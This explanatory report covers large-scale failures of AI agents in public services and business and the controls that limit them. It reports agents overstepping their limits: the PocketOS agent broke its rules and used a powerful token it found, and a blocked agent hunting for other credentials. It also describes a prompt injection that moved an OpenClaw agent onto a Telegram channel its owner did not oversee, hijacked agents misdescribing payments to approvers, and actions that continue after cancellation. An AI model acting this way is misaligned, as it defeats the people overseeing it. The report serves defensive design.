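A benefits agency uses an AI agent to process 4,000 reports a day from people whose circumstances have changed. After a model update, the agent reads monthly wages as weekly ones in 5 per cent of cases, or 200 a day. It therefore overestimates these people's income more than fourfold, and cuts or stops their payments. Every system is running normally, so the first sign is a rise in complaints, which are common anyway. The agency takes 20 working days to find the cause. By then 4,000 households have lost money, and some have missed a rent payment.

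The agency switches the agent off, and a second problem begins. New reports keep arriving at 4,000 a day, and the remaining staff can process only some of them by hand. The time needed to clear the backlog is

days without the agent × (daily arrivals − manual capacity) ÷ (restored capacity − daily arrivals)

The table assumes that the repair takes ten working days.

| Cases staff can process by hand each day | Total daily capacity once the agent returns | Backlog after ten days | Working days to clear it |
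|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 30,000 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 4,400 | 30,000 | 75 |

The repair takes ten days in every row, but an agency that cut its staff after adopting the agent, and then bought only slightly more capacity than it normally needs, takes three and a half months to recover. News reports would probably understate this as a two-week outage.

The agency still has to correct the wrong decisions. It made 80,000 decisions during the 20 days and doesn't know which 4,000 are wrong. If the agent stored the wage it used for each decision, a program can compare those wages with the original reports in an afternoon. If it stored only the outcomes, staff have to recheck all 80,000 files. At 1,000 a day, on top of the backlog, that takes 80 working days, and a family may lose its home while waiting for its review.

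Other public bodies may also have acted on the error. A school that gives free meals to children whose parents receive the benefit may have stopped those meals, and a council may have withdrawn help with rent. When the agency corrects its records, these bodies also need to receive the correction and act on it.

A tax agency that sends refunds to people who aren't due them has to recover the money from recipients who may have spent it. Errors in health records can harm patients before any backlog forms. If an agent drops a penicillin allergy while merging two records, switching the agent off doesn't restore the missing entry. The patient is in danger at the next prescription, and copies of the incomplete record may already have reached a hospital and a pharmacy.

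Australia's Robodebt scheme is a real example of the early part of this path, although it used simple automation, not AI agents. It estimated people's fortnightly income by averaging their annual income, and demanded repayment of debts that many of them didn't owe. The government ran it for years, with the computers working throughout, before abandoning it in 2019 and repaying the money. The intrusion into the Medicare statistics portal involved an agent but no patient records, so we can learn little from it about this kind of harm.

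### One contract, many departments

Public bodies do not yet appear to rely on agents for such decisions on a large scale. In the US survey described earlier, far more agencies were exploring or testing agents than deploying them. Jackson notes that the US government is rapidly adding AI to systems ranging from routine administration to national defence.

Governments also tend to buy centrally. In August 2025, for example, the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced a deal that let any executive-branch agency use OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. A central contract gets departments a lower price than they could negotiate separately and may save them from repeating a security review. It also makes it easy for the tax office, the benefits agency and the health department to end up with the same supplier without consulting each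 other.

That deal was for a chatbot, not an agent with access to payment records, but departments may well buy their agents in the same way. A shared contract matters most for a loss of service, such as the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which cut off every customer of that model. It matters less for wrong actions, because the harm depends on what each department lets its agent do. If the tax office lets its agent only draft letters while the benefits agency lets the same agent stop payments, an update that makes the agent misread wages will do far more harm at the benefits agency. The OECD's finding that governments mostly use a few commercial products shows that the suppliers overlap, but not how many departments have given those products the power to act.

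### What 272 experts thought likely

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent attempt to quantify AI risks. It reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held in three rounds from September to November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers.

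The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each expert rated only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would go on as they were, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk. The table gives the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

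| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The experts considered finance, information and national security the three most vulnerable sectors. They thought finance was particularly exposed to fraud, security weaknesses in AI systems and failures of those systems.

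The intervals in the table show how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much the experts agreed. An average of 20 per cent could mean that everyone said 20, or that a quarter of them said 65 and the rest said 5. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of the worst outcomes, even though typical estimates of expected harm were close together. Someone planning for a catastrophe should therefore not assume that a typical expert would say 20 per cent.

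None of these figures is the probability that AI agents will disrupt several sectors at once. The category of weapons and cyberattacks covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, and would include an attack on a bank that uses no AI agents. The dangerous capabilities category covers accidents as well as misuse, but it also includes bioweapons. Two other categories, risks from several AIs interacting and risks from security flaws in AI systems, are closer to the subject here, but neither was among the five most severe. The percentages can't be added together, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

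If anything, the estimates are probably too high. The panel members were AI risk specialists, some of whom volunteered, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a good forecasting record. Forecasting tournaments have produced figures of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but their threshold was 800 million deaths instead of one million. The survey ended before the Hugging Face breach and the other incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers in either direction.

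The $100 billion threshold is low for something called "catastrophic". It is less than seven times the $15 billion that Parametrix's chief executive gave as a possible worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike outage. The scale also has no level between $10 billion and $100 billion, so an expert who expected a $50 billion failure could not classify it correctly.

### The price of a payments catastrophe

Catastrophe scenarios assume that a disaster happens and estimate its cost. Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario in which a cyber attack on a major payments system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. The United States would lose $1.1 trillion, China $470 billion and Japan $200 billion.

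Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated the effect on the output of 107 countries. Infosecurity Magazine reports losses ranging from $2.2 trillion in the mildest of three versions to $16 trillion in the most extreme. The $3.5 trillion is an average of the three that must be weighted heavily towards the milder ones, because a simple average would be at least $6.8 trillion. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the average loss is a little under 1 per cent of five years' output, and the extreme case about 3 per cent.

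The Lloyd's scenario is about an attack on a payments system, not about AI agents. Agents could make such an attack easier to carry out, or could be its target, but the estimate doesn't depend on them. The scenario also assumes that an attack could cause disruption that wide, which is the hardest part to establish. Lloyd's is a market for insurance against disasters of this sort, so it has both expertise in pricing them and a reason to publicise them.

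Jackson relies on smaller scenarios that he developed with Frelinger in 2025, which do concern AI failures. They estimated costs ranging from millions to billions of dollars by analogy with past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. Estimates based on past events can't include unprecedented kinds of failure, but Jackson's point doesn't depend on them. A hundred incidents costing $1 billion each, none of which would look catastrophic on its own, would together reach the $100 billion that Saeri and colleagues told their experts to call catastrophic.

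### Would a large failure be short, or rare?

Past events mostly support the sceptics. Nearly all the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online within five days, and the 2025 Amazon outage lasted less than a day. UK markets absorbed the hedge funds' selling in March 2026. In July the Bank of England said that advances in AI had raised risks to financial stability, partly because of cyber attacks, but still described lenders as resilient, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). Uneven adoption also provides some protection, because firms that adopt agents in different years, for different work and with different permissions are less likely to fail together.

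As of December 2026, there is also no established case of AI agents causing a failure that stopped services in several sectors at once. No public service stopped in the two closest incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have reached its many users but did not, and the laboratories that shared a faulty test environment harmed only a handful of organisations in total.

However, two years without a disaster is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If agents had a one in ten chance of causing such a failure each year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of two years without one. Agents also had little authority over payments or benefits in those years, so even a longer record would be weak evidence about the risk when they have more.

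Nagaraj and Lee reply differently, arguing that past cyber attacks are a misleading sample because most attackers wanted money. Thieves have little reason to bring down a payments system they hope to keep stealing from. In one illustrative calculation, they assume that 5 per cent of attackers want disruption and that four-fifths of those succeed. The resulting 4 per cent of attacks are catastrophic and account for nearly all the losses in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that a history of small, contained thefts is uninformative about large attacks.

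As stated, this argument goes too far. If 4 per cent of attacks were catastrophic, a run of 100 attacks without a catastrophe would happen less than 2 per cent of the time, so a long history without one would be good evidence that the true share is lower. The argument is stronger when combined with the paper's claim that a shared supplier becomes worth attacking only once enough firms depend on it. With the paper's invented numbers, an attacker seeking disruption would switch to the shared supplier at about five dependent firms, and one seeking profit at about 36. Attacks before that point are very weak evidence about attacks after it. The real thresholds are unknown, and they could be so high that no attacker ever reaches them.

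The best reply to the sceptics is that agents could cause a different kind of failure, not that they could cause more failures. CrowdStrike and Amazon recovered quickly because the fault was obvious and there was a working state to restore. When an agent has spent 20 days stopping the wrong people's benefits, or an attacker has been quietly altering a ledger, the fault is not obvious and there is no such state to restore. Robodebt lasted for years without any machine breaking down. Familiar kinds of outage will probably stay short even when agents are involved, and good backups and overnight work by staff will fix most of them. Wrong decisions made at scale by a system that appears to be working could last much longer, and quick recoveries from past outages are little reason to expect otherwise.

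## Preventing large failures through permissions, identity and separation

Before a failure begins, an organisation can reduce four things: the chance that an agent does something harmful, the damage it can do (blast radius), the chance that a failure spreads from one agent to another (transmission), and the share of agents that one fault can reach (shared exposure). Each preventive measure mainly changes one or two of these. For example, narrower permissions limit the damage an agent can do but don't make its decisions any better. Adding a second model supplier reduces shared exposure, but an agent running on either model could still do as much damage as before.

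| Measure | What it mainly reduces | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk tasks only | Blast radius | Dangerous access attached to a harmless-looking task |
| Least privilege, checked at every request | Blast radius | Harmful actions within the permitted range |
| Separate identities and short-lived credentials | Transmission, and the time a thief has | Hijacking the agent that rightfully holds the credential |
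| Approval before irreversible actions | Chance of harm | A tired or deceived approver |
| Removing a dangerous ability | Chance of that particular harm | Another route to the same result |
| Segmentation | Transmission | Connections that staff open for convenience |
| More than one model or supplier | Shared exposure | Weaknesses that the models have in common |

### Low-risk tasks only

The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners advise organisations to confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They suggest starting with tightly limited access, widening it as staff learn how the agent behaves, and narrowing it again after failures. They recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards and test methods mature.

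The agencies also acknowledge that agents already support critical infrastructure and defence. They give detailed advice on approving high-stakes actions, which organisations would not need if they used agents only for low-risk tasks. Presumably, the agencies mean low-risk use to be the default and the other controls to be for organisations that use agents for riskier tasks anyway.

An organisation has to judge an agent's access as well as its task, because a task can look safer than it is. The PocketOS agent's task was routine, and the danger came from a powerful token it could access. However, restricting access makes an agent less useful. An agent that may not access payments or customer records, for example, will save a finance department much less time.

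The agencies' recommendations are expert judgement. The agencies give no figures for how much any of them reduces harm, and they warn that gaps in current tests make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably.

### Permissions checked at every request

An agent's task can change from one minute to the next, so the agencies recommend that a central service check the agent's authority at every request. When a procurement agent tries to pay an invoice, the payment system checks with this service whether the agent may pay this amount to this supplier for this order. If the agent is given extra rights for one step, it loses them as soon as that step is done.

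This would have stopped the server-buying agent in the Australian report from relying on a spending limit that its manager had since lowered.

A programmer can list the permissions a script needs by reading it, but an agent's needs are hard to know in advance because it chooses its steps as it works. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for such a system, and leave the question open. Suppose a firm's permissions cover 97 per cent of the 10,000 tasks its agents attempt each day. The other 300 tasks stop until someone grants more access, and the easiest way to shorten that queue is to widen every agent's permissions. A blocked agent may also look for another credential, as the one at PocketOS did.

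Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. The procurement agent that paid £28,000 to a fraudster was allowed to edit contracts and to pay invoices that matched them, and both requests would have passed if checked separately. Booth and colleagues raise a similar problem with information. An employee might be entitled to see the travel bookings, the meeting-room calendar and the recruitment plan, but not to know about the merger that an agent could infer from all three.

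Every agent also comes to depend on the central service. If it fails, the organisation must either halt its agents or let them act unchecked. If thousands of organisations rent the service from the same company, each limits how far damage can spread within its own systems, but all of them become exposed to a failure at that company.

### Separate identities and chains of delegation

If forty agents share one token, a thief who copies it gets the access of all forty, and the logs don't show which agent it was stolen from. Staff may hesitate to cancel the token because that would stop all forty agents. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and keys, and refusing access to any agent not on a central register. Staff should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running, because agents from an abandoned pilot may still have access.

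Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use a stolen copy. In the Drift breach, tokens that expired after an hour would not have stopped the intruder from copying Cloudflare's support cases, because the copying took only minutes. But the intruder had first explored the account on several days, which would have required new tokens. An intruder who is still inside the system that stores or issues tokens can get new ones.

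The agencies also want agents to give fresh cryptographic proof of their identity before every privileged request, so that an attacker cannot make these requests with a copied token alone. This does not protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can still prove its identity.

A chain of delegation records who passed authority to whom. For example, an office manager authorises a procurement agent to spend £30,000 on laptops, and that agent starts a second agent to collect quotes, with permission to email three suppliers until Friday. If the second agent tries to place an order, the ordering system can trace the record back, find that nobody granted that right, and refuse the order. The agencies would forbid agents from changing their own privileges. They would let an agent delegate without approval only if the grant is recorded and has an expiry time.

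The same record helps against confused deputies. When an employee asks a calendar bot about the chief executive's meetings, the calendar can check that both the bot and the employee are allowed to see them. This works only if every system along the way passes on the whole record, which an old ordering system that accepts only the agent's name can't do.

### NIST's agent identity project

Most of these mechanisms already exist for people's accounts and conventional software. NIST, the US standards institute, plans a project to show how organisations could apply them to agents. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues lists the standards NIST is considering.

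| Job | Standard |
|---|---|
| Let agents find and use tools in a consistent way | Model Context Protocol (MCP) |
| Issue tokens that set out what an agent may do | OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 |
| Confirm who a user or agent is | OpenID Connect |
| Give each running program a cryptographic identity | SPIFFE, with its software implementation SPIRE |
| Create, update and remove accounts across many systems | SCIM |
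| Apply detailed access rules that can change with events | Next Generation Access Control |

Some of these standards already work together. MCP, for instance, uses OAuth as its main way of authorising agents. The paper's questions to the public cover harder problems, such as whether an agent should keep one identity or get a new one for each task, and how to tie an approval to the person who gave it. None of the listed standards provides a way to detect whether a correctly identified agent is following planted instructions.

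The project would cover agents that an enterprise uses for office work, security, and software development. Its initial phase leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help a firm control its own purchasing agent, but not an unknown seller's agent that contacts the firm. External agents matter more for failures that spread between organisations.

Public comments closed on 2 April 2026. The listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), reports more than 600 formal responses and still describes the project as planned. NIST intends to produce a practice guide based on a working example built in its laboratories with commercial technology. In December 2026, organisations could use the individual standards but probably did not yet have the guide.

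### Approval before irreversible actions

An approval step lowers the chance that a harmful action takes effect. The agencies recommend it for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent can get this decision wrong in the same way as the action itself. A person should review any request to delete logs before it is carried out.

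Human approval becomes less useful when agents ask for it too often. In the earlier example, agents complete 10,000 tasks a day and make one destructive error per 100,000 tasks. If a person spent 30 seconds approving each task, the approvals would take 83 hours a day, the work of ten to eleven full-time staff. Each of them would see a destructive request about once every hundred working days, and would soon learn that clicking "approve" is nearly always right.

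Suppose that only 1 per cent of the tasks involve an irreversible action, and that these include all the destructive errors. One person could spend five minutes on each of the 100 daily requests and would see a destructive one every ten days. Compared with reviewing every task, this covers the same errors with a tenth of the staff and gives each request ten times as much attention. It depends on classifying actions correctly, because an irreversible action misclassified as reversible gets no check.

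In the anonymous account described earlier, approval fatigue led three developers to turn off their coding agents' approval requests altogether. Nagaraj and Lee assume a similar effect in an illustrative simulation, where reviewers have limited capacity and check a smaller share of actions when many need attention at once. The first unit of review capacity reduces their measure of extreme losses by $4,056, but a unit added near the limit reduces it by only $589. A faulty model update at many firms would create a surge of actions needing review, so reviewers could be least effective during the most serious failures.

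An approver also needs accurate information. A hijacked agent can describe a fraudulent payment as routine, so the approval screen should show the recipient and amount from the payment instruction itself, next to the original order. The approver would then see if a payment was going to a stranger, but could still miss a slightly inflated payment to the right supplier.

Software can do some of the reviewing. For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, with a person added when the stakes are high. But agents running on the same model may make the same mistake. The tests described earlier, which OpenAI and Anthropic ran on their own automatic reviewers, suggest that such reviewers can catch many dangerous actions, but they don't show how well a human would have done.

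### Removing dangerous abilities

An organisation can also make an action impossible for the agent rather than only forbidding it, since an agent can break its rules, as the PocketOS agent did. Nagaraj and Lee give several examples. A trading firm can set the system that sends orders to the exchange to reject any order above a fixed size. A coding agent can work with read-only files and no production credentials. A customer service agent can have no means of issuing payments. Software can remove sensitive data from text before it reaches the model.

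Limits on an agent's permissions work the same way whether the agent is mistaken, hijacked or badly instructed, and they don't depend on anybody noticing the problem. They fail if the agent can get the same result another way. An agent that can't delete a database may still be able to ask a second agent to do it, or find an access token that allows it. Limits also leave work for someone else. If a coding agent can't change production files, for example, someone else has to repair an overnight outage.

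In Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative calculation, a unit of prevention costs four times as much as a unit of review, but the cheapest acceptable design removes 99 per cent of the dangerous actions. This result follows largely from an assumption about what review can do.

### Does only prevention work against irreversible harm?

Nagaraj and Lee claim that when harm is both irreversible and shared by many agents, only prevention reduces it. They first consider a single agent that causes a catastrophe in 0.59 per cent of its sessions, where each catastrophe costs at least $50,000. Catastrophes then make up 59 per cent of the worst 1 per cent of sessions, so the average loss in that group is at least $29,500. In their simulation, where many catastrophes cost much more than the minimum, the average is about $148,000.

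The organisation in the example can tolerate an average loss of $2,500, but catastrophes alone contribute $148,000 to its average. Nagaraj and Lee assume that neither review nor the ability to reverse actions affects catastrophes, so more of either can eliminate the ordinary losses, but only prevention can bring the average below $148,000.

For many agents exposed to a common fault, the average loss per agent in the worst cases has a similar minimum. If catastrophes happen only when the common fault occurs, it is

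*θ* × *φ* × *g* × (1 − *c*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *t*)

where *θ* is the cost of one catastrophe, *φ* is the chance that an exposed agent causes one during the fault, *g* is the share of agents exposed, *c* is the share of the dangerous ability that prevention removes, and *p* is the probability of the fault. As before, *t* sets how extreme the cases are.

For example, let *θ* be £100,000, *φ* 0.5, *p* 1 per cent a year and *t* 0.95, so the formula describes the worst 5 per cent of years. If every agent is exposed and nothing has removed the ability, the loss is £10,000 per agent. Halving either the exposed share or the remaining ability reduces it to £5,000, and halving both reduces it to £2,500. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding more doesn't reduce the loss per agent. Monitoring doesn't appear either, because in this model it acts too late.

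Reducing *g* is harder than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that agents outside the exposed group have no common fault of their own. Moving half the agents to tasks where they can't cause the catastrophe would halve the £10,000 loss, but moving them to a second, equally fallible model would leave it unchanged, for the same reason as in the earlier example with two suppliers.

#### When approval counts as prevention

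Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their result weakens if review can block the irreversible action. If review stops a fraction *q* of the catastrophes, the minimum loss is multiplied by 1 − *q*. In the single-agent example, review would have to stop about 98 per cent of catastrophes to bring the minimum loss from $148,000 to below $2,500. Review could therefore work, although that standard is demanding.

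In another simulation in the same paper, reviewers can block catastrophes. They stop 90 per cent of the harmful actions they examine, but don't have time to examine everything. Review alone can reduce the chance of a catastrophe to 6.6 in 10,000 sessions, which is within the organisation's limit of one in 1,000 but would still mean about 660 catastrophes a year at a million sessions a year. The rates are invented, but the example shows why an organisation that runs agents on a large scale can't rely on a reviewer who is right most of the time.

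Their argument about monitoring assumes that the irreversible step happens instantly, so a monitor detects it only when it is complete. A delay between starting the action and making it final may give people time to intervene. Railway's 48-hour delay does this, and would have saved the PocketOS database. Nagaraj and Lee classify such delays and confirmation steps as prevention, because these change what the agent can do by itself. They also accept sending an irreversible action through a separate process with its own authorisation.

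Human approval can therefore be either detection or prevention. If an agent can make payments on its own and a reviewer checks some of them, the review is a form of detection, and the agent may pay before anyone objects. If the payment system blocks each payment until a person approves it, the agent cannot pay alone, which is prevention by Nagaraj and Lee's definition. The person can still approve a fraudulent payment.

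This makes the claim partly true by definition, since only a control that works before the act counts as prevention. It still has practical value. An organisation should put its strongest controls in front of irreversible actions and have the receiving system enforce them. But the claim doesn't show that people must be left out of the process, or that removing an ability is always better than requiring good approval.

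### Segmentation and second suppliers

Segmentation reduces transmission, but how much it affects the size of an outbreak depends on the threshold described earlier. The agencies recommend putting high-risk agents in separate environments, controlling what passes between them, and preventing them from changing their own logs. They also suggest dividing work into roles, such as having one agent read and another act. Text from a stranger may then hijack the reading agent, but that agent can't make payments or delete files.

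The divisions between segments tend to weaken over time because people need to work across them. Ten segments have 45 possible connections between pairs. If staff open nine that together link all ten segments, a failure can spread from any segment to any other. Each opened connection may have a good reason, so someone needs to review them together. Segments that share a login service or a file store are also connected, though the network diagram may not show it.

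Using more than one model or supplier can reduce the risk that a single failure affects every agent, but this depends on how the organisation uses them. If it splits its agents between two models, each fault affects fewer agents, but faults happen more often. A spare model on standby helps when a supplier withdraws the main one, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, but it doesn't stop an attacker from hijacking the main model. Requiring two models to agree can catch some errors before they do harm, but work stops when either model is unavailable. This check also misses errors that both models make, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

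Each extra model needs its own tests, credentials and security reviews. Suppose a firm has 20 kinds of agent and retests them each time a supplier updates its model, which happens four times a year. The firm would run 80 rounds of testing a year with one model, and 160 with two if every agent must work on both. A small security team might be able to protect one model well but not two. A second model may still be worth having for a service that can't stop, but the firm should first check that the two suppliers don't run on the same cloud.

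One firm's choice of models also has little effect on its partners. Reid and colleagues point out that other organisations' agents will often use the same commercial models, and that a firm can't find out whether they do unless a shared agreement requires disclosure.

### Redesigning a payments agent

The procurement agent that paid the fraudster shows how these measures can work together. Suppose the firm pays 200 invoices a day from an account containing £6 million. The agent reads invoices and messages, edits contracts, and can pay anyone up to £50,000 at a time with a token that never expires. There is no daily limit, so an attacker who controls the agent could empty the account in 120 payments.

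In the new design, a reading agent with no access to payments or contracts copies each invoice into a form. A conventional program compares the form with the purchase order and with a register of suppliers' bank details, which no agent can edit. Before changing an entry in the register, an employee must call the supplier on a number the firm already had.

If everything matches, the program gets a token that expires after ten minutes and allows a single payment of that amount to that supplier. A person must approve every payment of £10,000 or more and the first payment to any new supplier. The bank limits payments without approval to £100,000 a day. On a typical day, 180 invoices are below £10,000 and total £90,000, so they go through automatically. Someone checks the other 20, which takes an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes each.

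| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who can receive money | Anyone | Suppliers on the register |
| Most that can leave in a day without approval | £6 million | £100,000 |
| Who can change bank details | The agent | An employee, after a phone call |
| What a stolen payment token allows | Unlimited payments of up to £50,000 | One payment, within ten minutes |
| What a hijacked agent can do | Edit contracts and pay | Fill in a form wrongly |

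The old fraud would now fail. The attacker's message could still reach the reading agent, but the agent could not change the bank details. A £28,000 invoice with a different account number would not match the register. If the model misread a decimal comma, the amount would not match the order.

Some fraud would still work. A dishonest supplier could deliver less than it invoiced for, and an employee could call the right number and reach an accomplice. Staff also have more work, and an urgent payment to a new supplier can't go out overnight. The firm has accepted these drawbacks to cut its maximum possible daily loss by a factor of sixty.

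The redesign also makes it easier to follow the agencies' main recommendation. Moving money is high-risk, but filling in a form that another system checks is much closer to low-risk. Because the agent only fills in forms, the firm can also test a second model fairly cheaply and keep it ready in case the supplier withdraws the first.

### When agents meet other organisations' agents

A firm can redesign its own payments agent but not a supplier's. Reid and colleagues note that once an agent has made a commitment to another organisation or sent it data, the agent's owner can't reverse this alone. They divide the controls for interactions between different organisations' agents into those that each organisation can apply itself, those that belong in an agreement between the organisations, and those that the operator of a shared marketplace or platform has to build.

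An organisation can restrict its agents to an approved list of tools and services, and have them treat any web address sent by another party as information, not as an instruction to connect. Without these limits, an attacker can move an agent onto a channel its owner does not oversee. Researchers at Zenity Labs did this by using a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent set up a new connection to the messaging service Telegram and accept messages there from a bot they controlled.

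Organisations should also limit the data an agent can see. Reid and colleagues suggest giving the agent placeholders in place of customers' names and dates of birth. Separate software inserts the real values when the message goes out, and only in the fields that the recipient is entitled to see. A hijacked agent then has little personal data to leak. The organisation can also give the agent a separate working memory for each partner, so that one supplier's prices don't end up in a message to another.

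The agreement should define terms such as "delivery" and "authorise payment", require joint tests, and name who will settle disputes. It may also have to make some controls compulsory. For example, if agents on a marketplace learn to keep prices high without being told to, their owners profit and have little reason to install a monitor that would stop them.

The operator can provide a shared identity system that links every agent to a responsible organisation. Without one, a seller whose agent has a record of broken promises could return under a new name. The operator can also keep a log that participants can't secretly alter. Each organisation signs the log's record of its own agents' actions, which commits it to that version of events but doesn't prove that the actions took place. Other tools let an agent prove that it has enough money for a purchase without revealing its bank balance.

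Reid and colleagues explain how these controls work and who could apply them, but report no measurements of how much they reduce harm. The controls also depend on cooperation that may not exist yet. A shared identity system is useful only if most of the important participants join, and NIST's project will not initially cover untrusted outside agents.

For transactions, Reid and colleagues recommend that both agents state the terms in a fixed format before committing, followed by a clearance period in which either owner can cancel. In the server purchase, the confirmation would have shown a price above the new $10,000 limit, and a one-day clearance period would have given the manager time to cancel. The seller would have to wait a day before shipping, so a marketplace might apply the delay only to large purchases.

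## Stopping a failure in progress and recovering from it

Preventive controls sometimes fail, and the damage then depends on how soon staff stop the agent and how much of its work they can undo. They have to notice the problem, decide to act, stop the agent, revoke its access, find out what it changed, restore the correct records and resume normal work.

Suppose an online retailer uses an AI agent to handle returns. After a model update, the agent starts refunding orders that nobody has sent back. It pays 20 refunds a minute, averaging £50 each. Staff notice after 15 minutes, when it has paid 300 wrong refunds. They need another 5 minutes to revoke its access, which brings the total to 400 refunds, or £20,000.

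### Limits, circuit breakers and short-lived tokens

Each row of the table changes one thing about the example.

| Change | Minutes to notice | Minutes to end access | Wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 | 400 |
| The fault starts at night and staff notice after eight hours | 480 | 5 | 9,700 |
| Tokens last an hour and staff can't cancel them early | 15 | Up to 60 | Up to 1,500 |
| Tokens last one minute | 15 | Up to 1 | Up to 320 |
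| The payment system accepts only 4 refunds a minute | 15 | 5 | 80 |
| Refunds above a running total of £2,500 need approval | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| A circuit breaker blocks the agent after two minutes | 2 | 0 | 40 |

Many services accept an access token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has cancelled it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests tokens that last about five minutes, which the agent has to keep renewing. Staff can then end its access by refusing the next renewal. Frequent renewals slow the agent down, but so does checking every token with the issuer instead. Shorter tokens also do not help in the first 15 minutes of a failure.

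The rate limit works this well only if staff notice the failure after a fixed time. If an alarm goes off after 300 suspicious refunds, an agent limited to 4 a minute takes 75 minutes to trigger it and pays 320 refunds in all. An alarm based on the share of refunds with no returned parcel would avoid this delay. A limit on value protects money but not data, since an email containing someone's address has no price.

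A circuit breaker is an automatic switch that stops a process when a measurement crosses a limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its allies recommend rules like this that cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The difficulty is false alarms. A breaker that checks an agent every two minutes makes 720 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 is a false alarm, a single agent stops by mistake about once a fortnight, but a company with 1,000 agents has 72 false stops a day. Its staff will probably loosen the limits or switch the breakers off.

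False alarms do less harm when the response is milder. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations that suspect misuse of an agent to disable its tools or make them read-only, and to require approval for high-impact actions. It also says that containment should be reversible. A circuit breaker that only removes an agent's ability to make payments can therefore be set to trip more easily than one that shuts the agent down. But if many firms buy the same breaker, one wrong figure in a shared data feed could stop all their agents at once.

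### Noticing and deciding

The retailer's agent would report 20 successful refunds a minute, and the payment system's records would match. Only comparing the refunds with the warehouse's list of returned parcels would reveal the fault. The Five Eyes agencies therefore recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against other records.

At Hugging Face, the length of the intrusion mattered more than its speed. Schneier quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or fewer than three a minute. The agents got through that many because they had four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

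Staff may also notice a problem and let it continue, as OpenAI's responders did two weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to Axios, the company later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

An organisation can decide in advance how likely a fault must be before staff stop an agent. If stopping the refund agent costs the retailer £50 a minute in delayed work, and a real fault costs £1,000 a minute, the retailer should stop the agent when the chance of a real fault is above 5 per cent. For an agent that helps to dispatch ambulances, stopping it could lead to deaths, so staff would need stronger evidence or a safer way to stop it. If the threshold is written down, the engineer on duty at night can act without asking a director for permission.

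Few organisations seem this well prepared. ISACA (2026), an association for IT auditors and security specialists, polled more than 3,400 people in these and related jobs. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56 per cent did not know, 32 per cent said within an hour and 7 per cent said longer. The retailer's agent would pay 1,200 refunds in an hour. In ISACA's separately published European results, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent said within half an hour.

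The poll covers AI systems of all kinds, and the times are estimates that respondents may never have tested. *The AI incident response plan most organisations still don't have* (Norton, 2026) reports that only 12 per cent of respondents said shutdown or override procedures were regularly tested. Norton is vice chair of the board of ISACA, which sells training in AI governance.

### Why the agent may keep going

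A stop command can fail in the software that runs the agent. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six ready-made software frameworks for building agents, including LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In all six, at least one kind of action could still take effect after the framework had reported the agent's run as cancelled. Cancelling stops the model from choosing further steps, but a tool that is already running may finish its job. Five of the frameworks can also pause an agent for approval, and in all five, other actions from the same step went ahead during the pause.

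Khan estimates that a failed cancellation lets one extra action through, so an agent might issue 401 refunds instead of 400. The extra action matters more if it is a deletion, or if a company cancels thousands of agents at once. Khan proposes a separate gate that every action must pass through, which added about a millisecond to each change in tests. This works only if the agent cannot bypass the gate. The study is a preprint by one person, who also designed the gate, so independent tests would be useful.

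An agent may also have handed work to other agents or systems. In its 20 minutes, the refund agent might have started sub-agents, queued payments for the bank's evening run and scheduled a job for the next day. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why the usual signs of a successful stop are not enough.

| What staff see | What may still happen |
|---|---|
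| The system confirms the cancellation | Sub-agents finish their tasks, and other services act on queued messages |
| The agent's program exits | Remote tasks and scheduled jobs run on time |
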